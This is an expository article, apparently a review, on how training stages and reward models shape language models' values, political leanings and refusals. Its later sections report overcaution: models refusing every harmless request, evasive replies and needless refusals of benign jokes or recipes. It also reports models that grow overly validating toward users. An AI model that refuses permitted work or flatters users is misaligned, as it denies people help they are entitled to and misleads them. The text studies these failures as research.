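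Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing text and responding in dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues cite later studies in which PPO did better. The choice of algorithm may affect a model's values less than β, the reference model and the comparison pairs do, though this can't be confirmed from the formula for the optimal model because actual training rarely reaches that optimum.

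### Why real training ends up somewhere else

The formula assumes that the network can give any probability to any answer and that training finds the best solution. In practice, training on one prompt also changes answers to others, so changing a model's advice about jobs affects its advice about marriage. Training also runs for a limited number of steps. GX-Chen and colleagues show that each step of the standard method pushes the model toward the best solution, so a developer who stops early gets results between the reference model's and those in the table. Xiao and colleagues believe that OpenAI has used early stopping, and say that it reduces the distortion without removing it, because training still moves toward the same solution.

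Sampling is another obstacle, because PPO and GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model writes during training. If the model recommends the job once in a hundred attempts, a run with a few samples per prompt may never produce that answer, in which case training can't make it more common, even if raters preferred it.

Missing the ideal solution doesn't always make a model more moderate, though. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a network that cannot represent the ideal mix of answers but can easily learn to write one good answer word for word. With a weak penalty, this may be the best the network can do. Training would then concentrate on a few fixed answers even though the ideal solution was varied. This is a qualitative prediction about tasks where answers are simply right or wrong, so it may not apply to advice about jobs.

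A stronger penalty has a drawback too. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a study of mathematical training, tried GRPO with β = 0.04, which it calls substantially larger than its usual setting. It reports that the penalty delayed the collapse of training but considerably lowered accuracy because the model stayed too close to its starting point. Developers who want capable models therefore have a reason to keep β small, and the same setting may then apply to questions of opinion.

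Some researchers propose changing the reward instead. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure toward a single answer, and that a KL penalty only resists it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by how often the model already produces that outcome. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, so that all answers above some quality threshold are equally probable at the optimum. This makes sense for a math problem with several valid solutions, but on a contested moral question someone would have to decide which positions meet the threshold.

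### The reward model's own values

So far the rewards have come entirely from the raters' votes. But a reward model also has to score answers that no rater has seen, and its network was pretrained before it was trained on any comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated how that pretraining influences the scores.

They had ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma, score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The words came from lists that psychologists use to study two broad kinds of concern. "Agency" covers individual goals and includes words like freedom, success and ability. "Communion" covers relationships and includes love, family and friendship. These are roughly the two concerns that conflict in the question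 about the job.

Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed with prompts about the *worst* thing ever, so it is unlikely that each model family scores certain words highly whatever the question. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect.

Both families still had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring words. On average, the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.67 and 2.33. Christian and colleagues also examined five moral concerns, such as fairness and loyalty, but most of the differences between the families on these did not reverse cleanly when the prompt was reversed, so they are harder to interpret.

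Besides their base model, the ten models differ in size and training data, which could explain some of the gap. To rule this out, the researchers trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, then narrowed as training raised the scores of words like "families" in the Llama version and "choice" in the Gemma version. About a third of the way through a run on roughly 77,000 pairs, the rankings settled with a gap still between them.

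The difference between Llama and Gemma shrank with more data. The researchers varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000 and concluded that it took roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate the difference. HH-RLHF has that many pairs, unlike PRISM. Even 100,000 may not always be enough, because reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after that many. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models had a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although that developer used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

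Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of the pretrained Llama and Gemma models, so it existed before anyone trained a reward model. They also calculated what reward would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. As in the algebra behind DPO, they treated the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities as a reward, but they used a version that gives little weight to improbable words. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of different sizes.

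The main weakness of this research is that it tested one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, which people rarely ask chatbots for. Longer answers in the group's earlier work followed similar patterns, but a reward model may still score a paragraph of career advice mostly on its clarity and tact. The researchers also inferred the effect on chatbots from the top-scoring words, and did not train a language model with each reward model to see how its advice changed. So there is good evidence that reward models inherit values, but the size of the effect on an assistant is still unknown. If a developer builds both the reward model and the reference model from the same base model, pretraining enters the formula through both r and π_ref.

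### Political leanings and whose opinions score highest

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. All three ordinary open reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. That might have reflected the raters' politics, so the researchers also trained reward models to tell true statements from false ones, without using human preferences. They trained base models of three sizes on four datasets of facts with political content removed, and left-leaning statements again scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations.

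The raters' politics can't explain the second result. The lean also varied by topic. It was strong on climate, energy and labor unions, but on taxes both kinds of reward model favored the right-leaning statements. Fulay and colleagues trained a very simple model that uses only short runs of words, to check whether the true statements shared a style with the left-leaning ones. Style seemed a likely explanation for one of the four datasets, but not for the others. They did not settle on a cause. The findings of Christian and colleagues make pretraining a plausible one, though that work did not test politics.

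One objection is that GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements. If it wrote more natural or more careful sentences for the left, the reward models might have preferred them for their writing rather than their politics. The researchers told it to match style and length and audited the results, but they acknowledge that GPT-3.5 could introduce bias. Another objection is that some political statements make factual claims. A reward model trained on science may score a statement about climate change highly because it is accurate, and calling this a political bias would be misleading. The result on taxes is harder to explain this way.

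Elle (2025) got a rather different picture in *Reward Model Perspectives*. Elle used seven open reward models to score every answer option for 493 questions from American opinion polls, then converted the scores into percentages to compare with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The choice of reward model mattered most for how close the match was overall, but the models ranked the groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and did worse with some religious groups and people at the political extremes.

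Both studies included UltraRM and a reward model from OpenAssistant, so some of the same models look left-leaning in one and closest to less-educated Southerners in the other. The method of comparison may partly explain this. If a reward model gives all the options similar scores, converting those scores to percentages gives nearly equal numbers. These will resemble the answers of any group whose members are divided, and differ from those of a group that mostly agrees, whatever the group believes. This would fit the poor match with people at the extremes. It also means that a good match in Elle's data doesn't necessarily show that the reward model favors that group's opinions.

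Under the KL-penalized objective, two reward models that rank answers identically can produce different language models. Suppose one puts answer A ahead of B by 0.405 and the other puts it ahead by 4.05. If the language model starts at 50/50 and β = 1, the first leads to a 60% chance of A and the second to 98%. Elle's further argument, that the consistent rankings matter because reward models with the same ranking would produce the same language model, is therefore not quite right.

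Elle tried telling the reward models which group to represent by describing a person's background, asking for an answer from that person's point of view, and including a sample survey response, but the effects were small and these prompts did not reliably help. On tests of social stereotypes, some models scored the stereotyped answer highest across most groups, while others had no clear preference. Elle used one question format, collected most of the data in 2024, and did not train language models on these rewards. Still, the results suggest that developers can't count on instructions to correct a reward model's leanings, and may have to change the comparisons or the base model.

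## Which training stage sets a model's values

A chatbot that won't take sides on abortion could have acquired the habit at several stages of training. The web text in pretraining includes evenhanded writing, the example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may be neutral, and raters may have preferred neutral answers. The finished model looks the same in each case, so researchers look for the source by saving copies of the model during training (checkpoints) and asking each copy the same questions.

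### Example answers and the first stance

Bhatia and colleagues turned prompts from PRISM into 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each checkpoint answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral, and the researchers averaged these estimates by topic. They checked 100 answers by hand, and GPT-4o's judgments matched their own.

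They trained four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, on one of two popular SFT datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains short tasks with answers from an earlier OpenAI model. Both datasets are meant to teach instruction-following, not political views. The table shows how much the share of neutral answers changed during SFT, in percentage points.

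| Topic | Llama 3B, WildChat | Llama 3B, Alpaca | Qwen 4B, WildChat | Qwen 4B, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +73 | +10 | +58 | +4 |
| Economic and social policy | +66 | +14 | +59 | +21 |
| Immigration | +38 | +1 | +36 | +5 |
| Climate change | +25 | 0 | +14 | −1 |

The models took on the most common stance in their training data. Of the WildChat conversations that resembled the test questions, 62.8% were neutral, while 61.9% of the similar Alpaca examples were supportive. One question was whether abortion should be legal and free under any circumstances. The Llama base model wrote that it should be, but only in the first three months. The version trained on WildChat replied that it had no personal opinions and described both sides, while the version trained on Alpaca answered yes.

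Most of these changes were nearly complete at the first checkpoint, about 9% of the way through training. For WildChat, this checkpoint came after 500 updates of 128 conversations each, or 64,000 conversations, so the values may have settled much earlier than the researchers could observe.

Bhatia and colleagues suspect that WildChat makes models neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking positions. But GPT-3.5 was itself trained with RLHF, so a tendency that a model learns in SFT may have come from another company's preference training.

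### Preference pairs with and without a difference in values

The researchers continued training these models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO or SimPO. They describe the resulting changes in stance as minimal or absent, but some of the changes they report are larger. With UltraFeedback, SimPO raised the share of answers supporting climate action by 27 percentage points and lowered the neutral share by 24. SFT on WildChat had raised the neutral share on this topic by 25 points, so SimPO almost cancelled that increase. On abortion, the changes were 13 points or less for all three algorithms, compared with 73 points during SFT.

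To test whether the small value gap in these datasets was responsible, Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked the supportive answers as chosen in one set of runs and the opposing answers as chosen in another. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of answers with the rewarded stance for the Llama 3B model previously trained with SFT on WildChat.

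| Topic | Rewarded stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Immigration | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0 | +30 | −1 |
| Death penalty | Oppose | +14 | +81 | −1 |

Preference optimization can clearly overturn a stance from SFT if the responses in each preference pair differ on it. Bhatia and colleagues write that DPO moves a model only partway when the rewarded stance was rare after SFT. This fits their immigration result but not their abortion result. Opposition to abortion rose by 90 points, so at least 90% of the answers opposed it after DPO, compared with at most 10% before.

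The difference between the algorithms is harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, and they found that a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. But the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was also 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO. They took these settings from earlier work, so the comparison reflects common practice, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the algorithms rather than their settings. SimPO has no such penalty, yet it changed the model less than DPO did, which suggests that the learning rate mattered.

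PPO sometimes changed stances too. In models that had been through SFT on Alpaca, rewarding opposing answers with PPO raised their share by up to 54 points. The appendix gives identical figures for Llama 3B and Qwen 4B for this setting, probably because of a copying error, so it is unclear which model they describe.

Bhatia and colleagues also state that a smaller β keeps a DPO-trained model closer to its reference model. This is probably a mistake, because the formula for the ideal solution implies the opposite, and they report the opposite for PPO. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, used DPO to train models to express particular values, and for most values a smaller β had a larger effect. When they trained for fairness, it appeared in 39% of answers at β = 0.9 and 82% at β = 0.01.

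### Olmo 3 and the willingness to refuse

An ordinary preference dataset can change a model's values considerably. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model through post-training and found that values related to safety rose during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and fell during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference data.

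Their test had 43,960 queries, each of which put two of 265 values in conflict without naming them. For each query, Claude Opus 4 wrote sample answers ranging from strongly against to strongly in favor of each value. A judge model used these samples to rate Olmo's answer on both values, and the value with the higher rating won. The researchers then used the Bradley–Terry formula to rank the values from these wins and losses, much as a reward model turns votes into scores.

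Safety-related values ranked low in the base model, which makes sense for a model that continues a harmful request as readily as any other. The SFT data included examples about safety, and values such as age-appropriateness and sensitivity to trauma moved up. These values fell again during DPO, while a group that included goal orientation, luxury and sexual freedom rose. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed the ranking least, perhaps because its rewards came only from tasks with checkable answers.

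Most of the decline during DPO happened because Olmo became less likely to refuse. In many of the test's queries, the sample answer that most favors a safety-related value is a refusal. For example, an answer that fully respects intellectual property may decline to reproduce a text. A model that refuses more often will therefore score higher on dozens of values at once. The researchers found the same pattern in 12 leading commercial models. Values associated with refusal ranked high in Claude models and low in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

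This makes a list of 265 values look more detailed than it is. When the researchers wrote new queries and sample answers that avoided refusals, the values still tended to rise and fall together, though less strongly. So a broader caution, most visible in refusals, may be behind the rankings.

Sun and colleagues also tried to predict the effect of DPO from the dataset alone. They recorded Olmo's activations, the numbers each layer of the network produces as it processes text, for the chosen and rejected answers and calculated the average difference between the two. They then used the sample answers to find a direction in the activations for each value and measured how far the average difference pointed in that direction. The predicted order of the changes had a correlation of 0.741 with the actual order, where 1 is a perfect match.

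The researchers think the method was mostly detecting the change in refusals. It predicts which values will rise more than others, but not how large the changes will be. It also failed on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where it predicted a safer model because the chosen replies were safer than the rejected ones, but Olmo became less safe. Many of the chosen replies were still worse than what Olmo would have written, and training on them seems to have pulled the model toward their level.

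In another experiment, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 16,000 of Olmo's own DPO pairs. Values associated with refusal rose, and the overall changes were larger than with the same pairs in their original order. After SFT, it was therefore easier to make Olmo more cautious than less cautious. The full DPO dataset, which has about 16 times as many pairs, still made Olmo less cautious.

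### Opinions mixed in known proportions

Neither of these studies controlled how many answers in the data took each side. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did, in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using questions from American opinion surveys. They picked questions on which Democrats and Republicans had different most common answers. They did the same for college graduates and people with no more than a high school education, and for evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

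Each comparison had 11 training sets, in which one group's answer appeared 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the time. Half of the questions went into the training data, each reworded in 25 ways, and the other half were used only for testing. Three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters went through SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both. Every stage before the last used an even mix of answers, so the last stage usually started from a model that didn't strongly favor either group.

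The researchers then counted how often a model's answer matched each group's. If 70% of the training answers were Democratic and 90% of the model's matching answers were Democratic, the model had amplified the imbalance by 20 percentage points. The table gives averages over the three models, the three comparisons and the eight uneven mixes from 10% to 90%. The largest possible average is 25 percentage points.

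| Training | Questions in the training data | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions in the training data, every sequence amplified the majority's opinion on average, as did 44 of the 45 combinations of model, comparison and sequence (the exception was Qwen3 on education, with GRPO before DPO). The negative numbers for new questions mean that the models' lean was weaker than the data's. It was still in the same direction, so training on some opinions influenced others.

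Part of the amplification comes from Liu and colleagues' scoring method, which recorded only the option to which the model gave the highest probability. A model that had learned a 60/40 split perfectly would always give the majority's answer the highest probability, and so would score 100%. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the full probabilities, they still found amplification, but less, especially after SFT alone. A chatbot that samples its answers would therefore reproduce the mix more faithfully after SFT than the table suggests.

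GRPO's low figures are surprising in theory. For each prompt, the researchers picked one group's answer at random, in proportion to its share of the mix, and rewarded the model for matching it. They used no KL penalty, so the model would earn the most reward on average by always giving the majority's answer. But GRPO learns by comparing several answers to the same prompt, so it learns little if the model gives the same answer eight times. DPO had already made the models very confident, which may be why GRPO changed so little. If so, its small effect reflects a lack of variety in the samples and doesn't mean that GRPO is fair to minorities.

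Amplification mostly disappeared when models learned to write out their reasoning before choosing an option. Their answers then followed the proportions in the data fairly closely, so a training set with more Democratic answers still produced a more Democratic model.

### Removing a lean that is already there

Liu and colleagues next used SFT to give 11 copies of Llama different political leans, from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, and then tried to bring them back to the middle. A second round of SFT on an even or nearly even mix of Republican and Democratic answers worked for every copy. DPO on an even mix left the copies near where they had started. DPO needed data with a clear majority of Democratic answers to return a strongly Republican copy to the middle.

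The previous section's formula predicts this contrast. SFT trains a model to imitate its data, so an even mix pulls the model toward an even split, but the same mix gives DPO no reward gap to learn from. Liu and colleagues also used a learning rate 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO, which alone would make SFT better at erasing the model's earlier leanings.

Sequences with both DPO and GRPO after the initial SFT were the least reliable. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama copies, 5 of the Qwen3 copies and 8 of the OLMo 2 copies did not reach the middle with any mix. This sequence had also amplified new imbalances the least, since a stage that barely responds to its data will neither exaggerate a lean nor correct one.

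Even when later training reversed a model's political lean, the old lean could easily return. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that SFT had made Republican and one further stage had made Democratic, then undid half of the parameter change from that last stage. On average, 59% of the Democratic answers turned Republican again, compared with 1% for models that had been Democratic throughout. Two models that give the same answers in a test can therefore react very differently to further changes, depending on how they were trained.

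A lean can also spread to other models. Developers often train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", a method called distillation. Liu and colleagues chose pairs of Llama teachers with opposite leans and had them answer 5,000 questions about commonsense, general knowledge or grade-school math, with no opinion questions among them. They then trained small Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers. With all three kinds of questions, the students' leans differed in the same direction as their teachers' did. The difference was smallest for the Qwen student.

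Ordinary distillation may transfer less, because these teachers were trained only on survey answers after pretraining, and their students still did no better than chance on commonsense questions. But the result matters for datasets such as Alpaca and Olmo 3's preference pairs, because other models wrote the answers. Removing the political questions from such data may not remove the political lean.

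### Side effects of rewarding one value

Arora and colleagues tested whether a developer can choose a model's values one at a time, using 15 values that included honesty, empathy, creativity and, for comparison, deception and violence. They combined four existing preference datasets and had a Mistral model list the values in each answer. For each value, they kept the pairs in which exactly one answer expressed it and marked that answer as chosen, whatever the original rater had preferred.

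The labels varied in quality. Human annotators confirmed the intended value in 77% of the answers on average, but in only 38% when that value was empathy. Arora and colleagues think people overlook empathy because they expect it from every chatbot.

The researchers applied DPO to eight models from three families. Some were base models, and others had already been through SFT or full post-training. They then asked the models for essays, poems and other texts about political issues and counted how often the rewarded value appeared. The average rose from 1–2% to 5–11% in base models, but only from about 3% to about 4% in post-trained models. Instructing the models to express the value had almost no effect on base models, but raised the figure to 16–54% in the others.

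Models trained and instructed to express one value also expressed related ones. Those targeting creativity also expressed innovation, those targeting justice expressed fairness, and those targeting honesty expressed respect and transparency. When given 500 harmful instructions, models targeting empathy, honesty or respect for the law refused more often than the original models. Those targeting creativity refused less often, even compared with those trained for violence or deception.

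All 15 values, even legality, which is unrelated to flattery, also made the models more validating and empathetic toward the user. Arora and colleagues see this as a risk, because people may come to depend on a chatbot that keeps affirming them.

However, the tests of refusals and validation compared the original models with models that had been trained with DPO and also instructed to express the value. In post-trained models, the instruction accounted for most of the increase in the value itself. It may also account for most of the side effects, in which case a company could cause them by changing a prompt, without any training.

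### Why the findings seem to conflict

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimization rarely changes a model's values, while Sun and colleagues found that it reversed part of what SFT had done. Both can be right because they measured different things. Bhatia and colleagues asked about contested political topics, and the two answers in a standard preference pair mostly agree on those. Much of Sun and colleagues' test of Olmo concerns whether to help with a questionable request, and pairs in which one answer helps and the other declines give a strong training signal on that choice. A single DPO run could therefore make a model more compliant and still leave it neutral on abortion. Nobody has yet given both tests to the same model, although Olmo's checkpoints are public.

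The effect of DPO also depends on the starting model. In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, DPO started from models with no strong lean and amplified whatever the data favored. When it started from a model with a strong lean, it preserved much of that lean. Arora and colleagues found that DPO had more effect on base models than on post-trained ones. An early stage has an advantage because there are fewer established habits to overcome.

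Developers also tend to use more data and higher learning rates in SFT than in preference training. Bhatia and colleagues used about 256,000 WildChat conversations for SFT but only 61,000 preference pairs, and their SFT learning rate was twice their DPO rate and 40 times their PPO rate. If SFT usually settles a model's stances, the amount of training may matter as much as the method. The Olmo result fits this explanation, since its DPO stage was unusually large.

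A training stage's influence on a value seems to depend on how far its data departs from what the model already does and how strongly the developer trains on that data, so the stage's name is a poor guide to its influence. A preference dataset about recipes and spreadsheets will probably not change a model's political views, but a supervised fine-tuning dataset on the same subjects could if its answers came from a model with a political lean.

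The lasting difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models suggests that pretraining matters. The other studies don't show that it is unimportant. Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out, and Liu and colleagues could not measure their base models' opinions, because these models picked the first option on at least 95% of the questions, whatever it was.

### Selecting a character

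Marks and colleagues give pretraining a larger role. In their view, post-training mostly selects and refines one of the characters that a base model can already write. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If the Assistant politely declines to help with a burglary, it is more likely to be a law-abiding character, who would probably also decline to help with tax fraud. The model can infer this because such traits tend to occur together in the people described in its pretraining data.

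This would explain why values move in clusters. It also fits another part of the Olmo research, which tested three versions of Llama, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. Their value rankings changed in similar ways, as one would expect if all three datasets pointed to the same reckless character.

Arora and colleagues' results on instructions are also consistent with selection. A post-trained model that rarely mentions fairness or privacy will do so often when told to, so it lacks only the tendency. But this shows only that the behavior was available after post-training, and the base models did not respond to the same instruction. They may have been capable of the behavior but failed to recognize the instruction as an instruction, as base models often do.

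Some of this evidence has a simpler explanation that doesn't involve character. If many values depend on a general willingness to refuse, then training that changes this willingness will change them all. A reckless character should also be less patient or less modest, whereas a change in refusals alone should not affect patience or modesty, which are unrelated to refusing. Some clustering remained in the Olmo test without refusals, though it was weaker. This gives some support to the character explanation, but the test still included many values related to safety.

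The distillation result is the hardest to explain with the persona account. The teachers answered the general-knowledge questions with single letters from A to D, and it is difficult to see how a list of letters could suggest a Republican or a Democrat, though a worked solution to a math problem might reveal something of its writer's style. Perhaps the letters carry traces of how post-training changed the teacher, such as a habit of choosing certain positions in a list, and these traces affect how the student answers surveys. That would be a side effect of shared parameters and would not involve a persona.

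Selection also doesn't fully describe what developers want from post-training. OpenAI's Model Spec calls for an assistant that helps a tobacco company with its business plan without commenting on the ethics, but still declines other requests. Few characters in novels or on web forums behave this way, so post-training would have to build some of the combination. Experiments on post-training alone can't settle how much it can build and how much it can only select. Researchers would have to vary the pretraining text, keep the post-training fixed and compare the resulting assistants.

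## How models are trained to refuse

Developers deliberately train models to refuse some requests, using prompts and labels collected for that purpose, whereas many of the changes described so far were side effects of training for something else. Developers have changed the method several times since 2022, mostly to stop models from refusing harmless requests or giving dismissive replies.

### How a refusal earns a reward

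If labelers following safety guidelines prefer a refusal to an answer that complies with a harmful request, RLHF makes refusals more likely. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, shows how a model responded to a request for a scam email asking for $10,000, before and after safety training. The early version wrote a plea from a traveler who had lost everything in a robbery. The later one declined, called scam emails unethical and suggested more legitimate ways to communicate.

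No developer can collect comparisons for every crime, so the training has to generalize, for instance from scam emails to forged invoices. Llama 2 generalized quickly. Meta's team gathered only a few thousand safety examples for supervised fine-tuning before switching to comparisons, because the model's safe answers were already often more detailed than the average annotator's. But a question about how to recognize a scam email shares much of its vocabulary with a request to write one. To teach the model the difference, developers also need to include harmless requests in its training and penalize it for refusing them.

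### A reward that never penalizes refusal

If every refusal in a dataset responds to a harmful prompt and labelers always preferred it, the reward model gets no examples of bad refusals, so it might give any polite refusal a score of 1. It might also give 0 to an answer that helps with a robbery, and 0.8 to a decent but imperfect answer about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

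In the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of refusing by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the refusal's score minus the helpful answer's score. The table uses β = 0.1.

| Request | Score for helping | Score for refusing | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 0 | 1 | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| Python, no bad refusals in the data | 0.8 | 1 | 5% | 28% |
| Python, bad refusals included | 0.8 | 0 | 5% | Under 0.1% |

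When the data contains no bad refusals, the model refuses the Python question 28% of the time, and at β = 0.05 it would refuse it 74% of the time.

OpenAI ran into an extreme case of this. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company's first model trained on human safety labels refused every safe request in a test. OpenAI had asked labelers to collect varied answers, but hadn't specified how many safe prompts should have a refusal among the bad answers. Only a third of them had one, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers fixed the problem by replacing one of the weaker answers to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50.

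With other data, preference training can make a model refuse less, as DPO did to Olmo 3.

### Evasive answers and explained refusals

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a milder version of the problem at Anthropic, where many models at one stage recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model probably only had to recognize a harmful request and reply "I can't answer that" to score well on it, which is much easier to learn than giving good advice.

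The red-teaming workers had also picked the *more* harmful of two replies, so the data contained examples of what to avoid but few excellent answers to harmful requests. The researchers wanted a model that would explain its objections and perhaps talk the user out of the plan. They called such a model a "hostage negotiator". In the meantime, they partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

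In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) attributed the evasiveness to crowdworkers having rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. After one objectionable question, the earlier assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. The new method began with a model trained only to be helpful. This model answered a harmful request, criticized its answer in light of a written principle, and rewrote it. Asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, for example, the model first suggested an app, then noted that this would invade the neighbor's privacy, and then advised against it and warned of legal trouble. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers, then ran reinforcement learning with AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness.

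Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm. However, Anthropic had told these evaluators to choose the less evasive reply when both were equally harmless. The workers who labeled the earlier training data had no such instruction. If they had, their labels might also have produced a less evasive model. So the comparison supports rewarding explanations, but is weaker evidence that AI labels are better than human ones.

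### Two reward models in Llama 2

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict sharply. Anthropic's preference models did much worse than chance on one when trained mainly on the other. Meta therefore trained two reward models for Llama 2, one to score helpfulness and one to score safety. It used the safety score as the reward if it had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score.

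In one of Meta's examples, an explanation of how Ponzi schemes work scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. Under the rule, this answer would earn a high reward if the prompt had no tag but a low one if it did, because helpfulness doesn't count for tagged prompts.

Meta also varied the amount of safety data from none to about 100,000 examples, while keeping the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000. The table shows how the model's answer to a request for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast changed with the amount of safety data.

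| Share of safety data used | Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | An insult about someone's mother, with a mild warning | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10% | A joke about wrinkles, with a reminder to be kind | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 25% | A refusal, then two gentler jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 50% | A refusal with advice about humor and no jokes | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 100% | Much the same | 0.93 | 0.38 |

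Needless refusals became more common as Meta added safety data, though the average helpfulness score across its test set stayed flat. Even with all the safety data, the model needlessly refused only about 1 in 2,000 ordinary prompts, but it did so much more often on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had designed to look suspicious, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

### Scoring answers against written rules

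Labelers also need to know what a good refusal looks like. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some labelers favored answers that gave people considering self-harm an American suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. Instructing an AI judge to choose the less harmful answer doesn't explain what a good refusal looks like either.

Mu and colleagues divided OpenAI's policy into short statements that a model could check one at a time, such as whether an answer contains a brief apology, criticizes the user or complies with the request. A grader model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and the method adds a weighted sum of these to the ordinary reward:

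total reward = r(x,y) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

For a request that the model should decline, a short and polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, which ranks above an answer with forbidden content. For a harmless request, a refusal lowers the reward directly, so training doesn't depend on collecting enough examples of bad refusals. The researchers labeled 518 answers by hand to tune the instructions for the model that grades answers. But this grader had to be a large model. The largest one judged 94% of statements correctly, and the smallest 44%.

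The table compares three models similar in size to GPT-4. In the human evaluation, members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

| Training | Safe answers, human evaluation | Harmless requests not refused, human evaluation | Safe answers, automated test | Harmless requests not refused, automated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 87.0% | 97.8% |
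| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 99.0% | 84.4% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |

The researchers combined the two human-evaluation figures into an F1 score, an average that is high only when both figures are. Rule-based rewards scored 97.1 and human labels 91.7. But F1 treats a harmful answer and a needless refusal as equally bad, which is a value judgment. By the automated figures, if harmful and harmless requests were equally common, the model trained with human labels would be the better choice for anyone who thinks a harmful answer is more than about twice as bad as a needless refusal. Most real requests are harmless, which favors the rule-based rewards.

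### Teaching the model the policy itself

In all these methods, the developer uses the rules to produce labels or scores, and the model infers the rules from those. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to teach the policy's text directly to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then adds the relevant part of its safety policy to the prompt and has the model reason about the policy before answering. Before fine-tuning on these examples, it removes the policy from the prompts but keeps the reasoning, so the model learns to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning to reward good use of the reasoning. A reward model with access to the policy provides the scores, and no person writes or labels the answers.

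OpenAI reports that o1, the first model it trained this way, was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Earlier methods had usually improved one but made the other worse. But o1 was also a stronger model with more time to think, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning the policy.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

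Even a model that knows the policy can misjudge a user's intentions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks material. OpenAI's o3 answered one in full and flatly refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. It should have withheld the details both times if they are dangerous, and it had no reason to refuse either request if they aren't.

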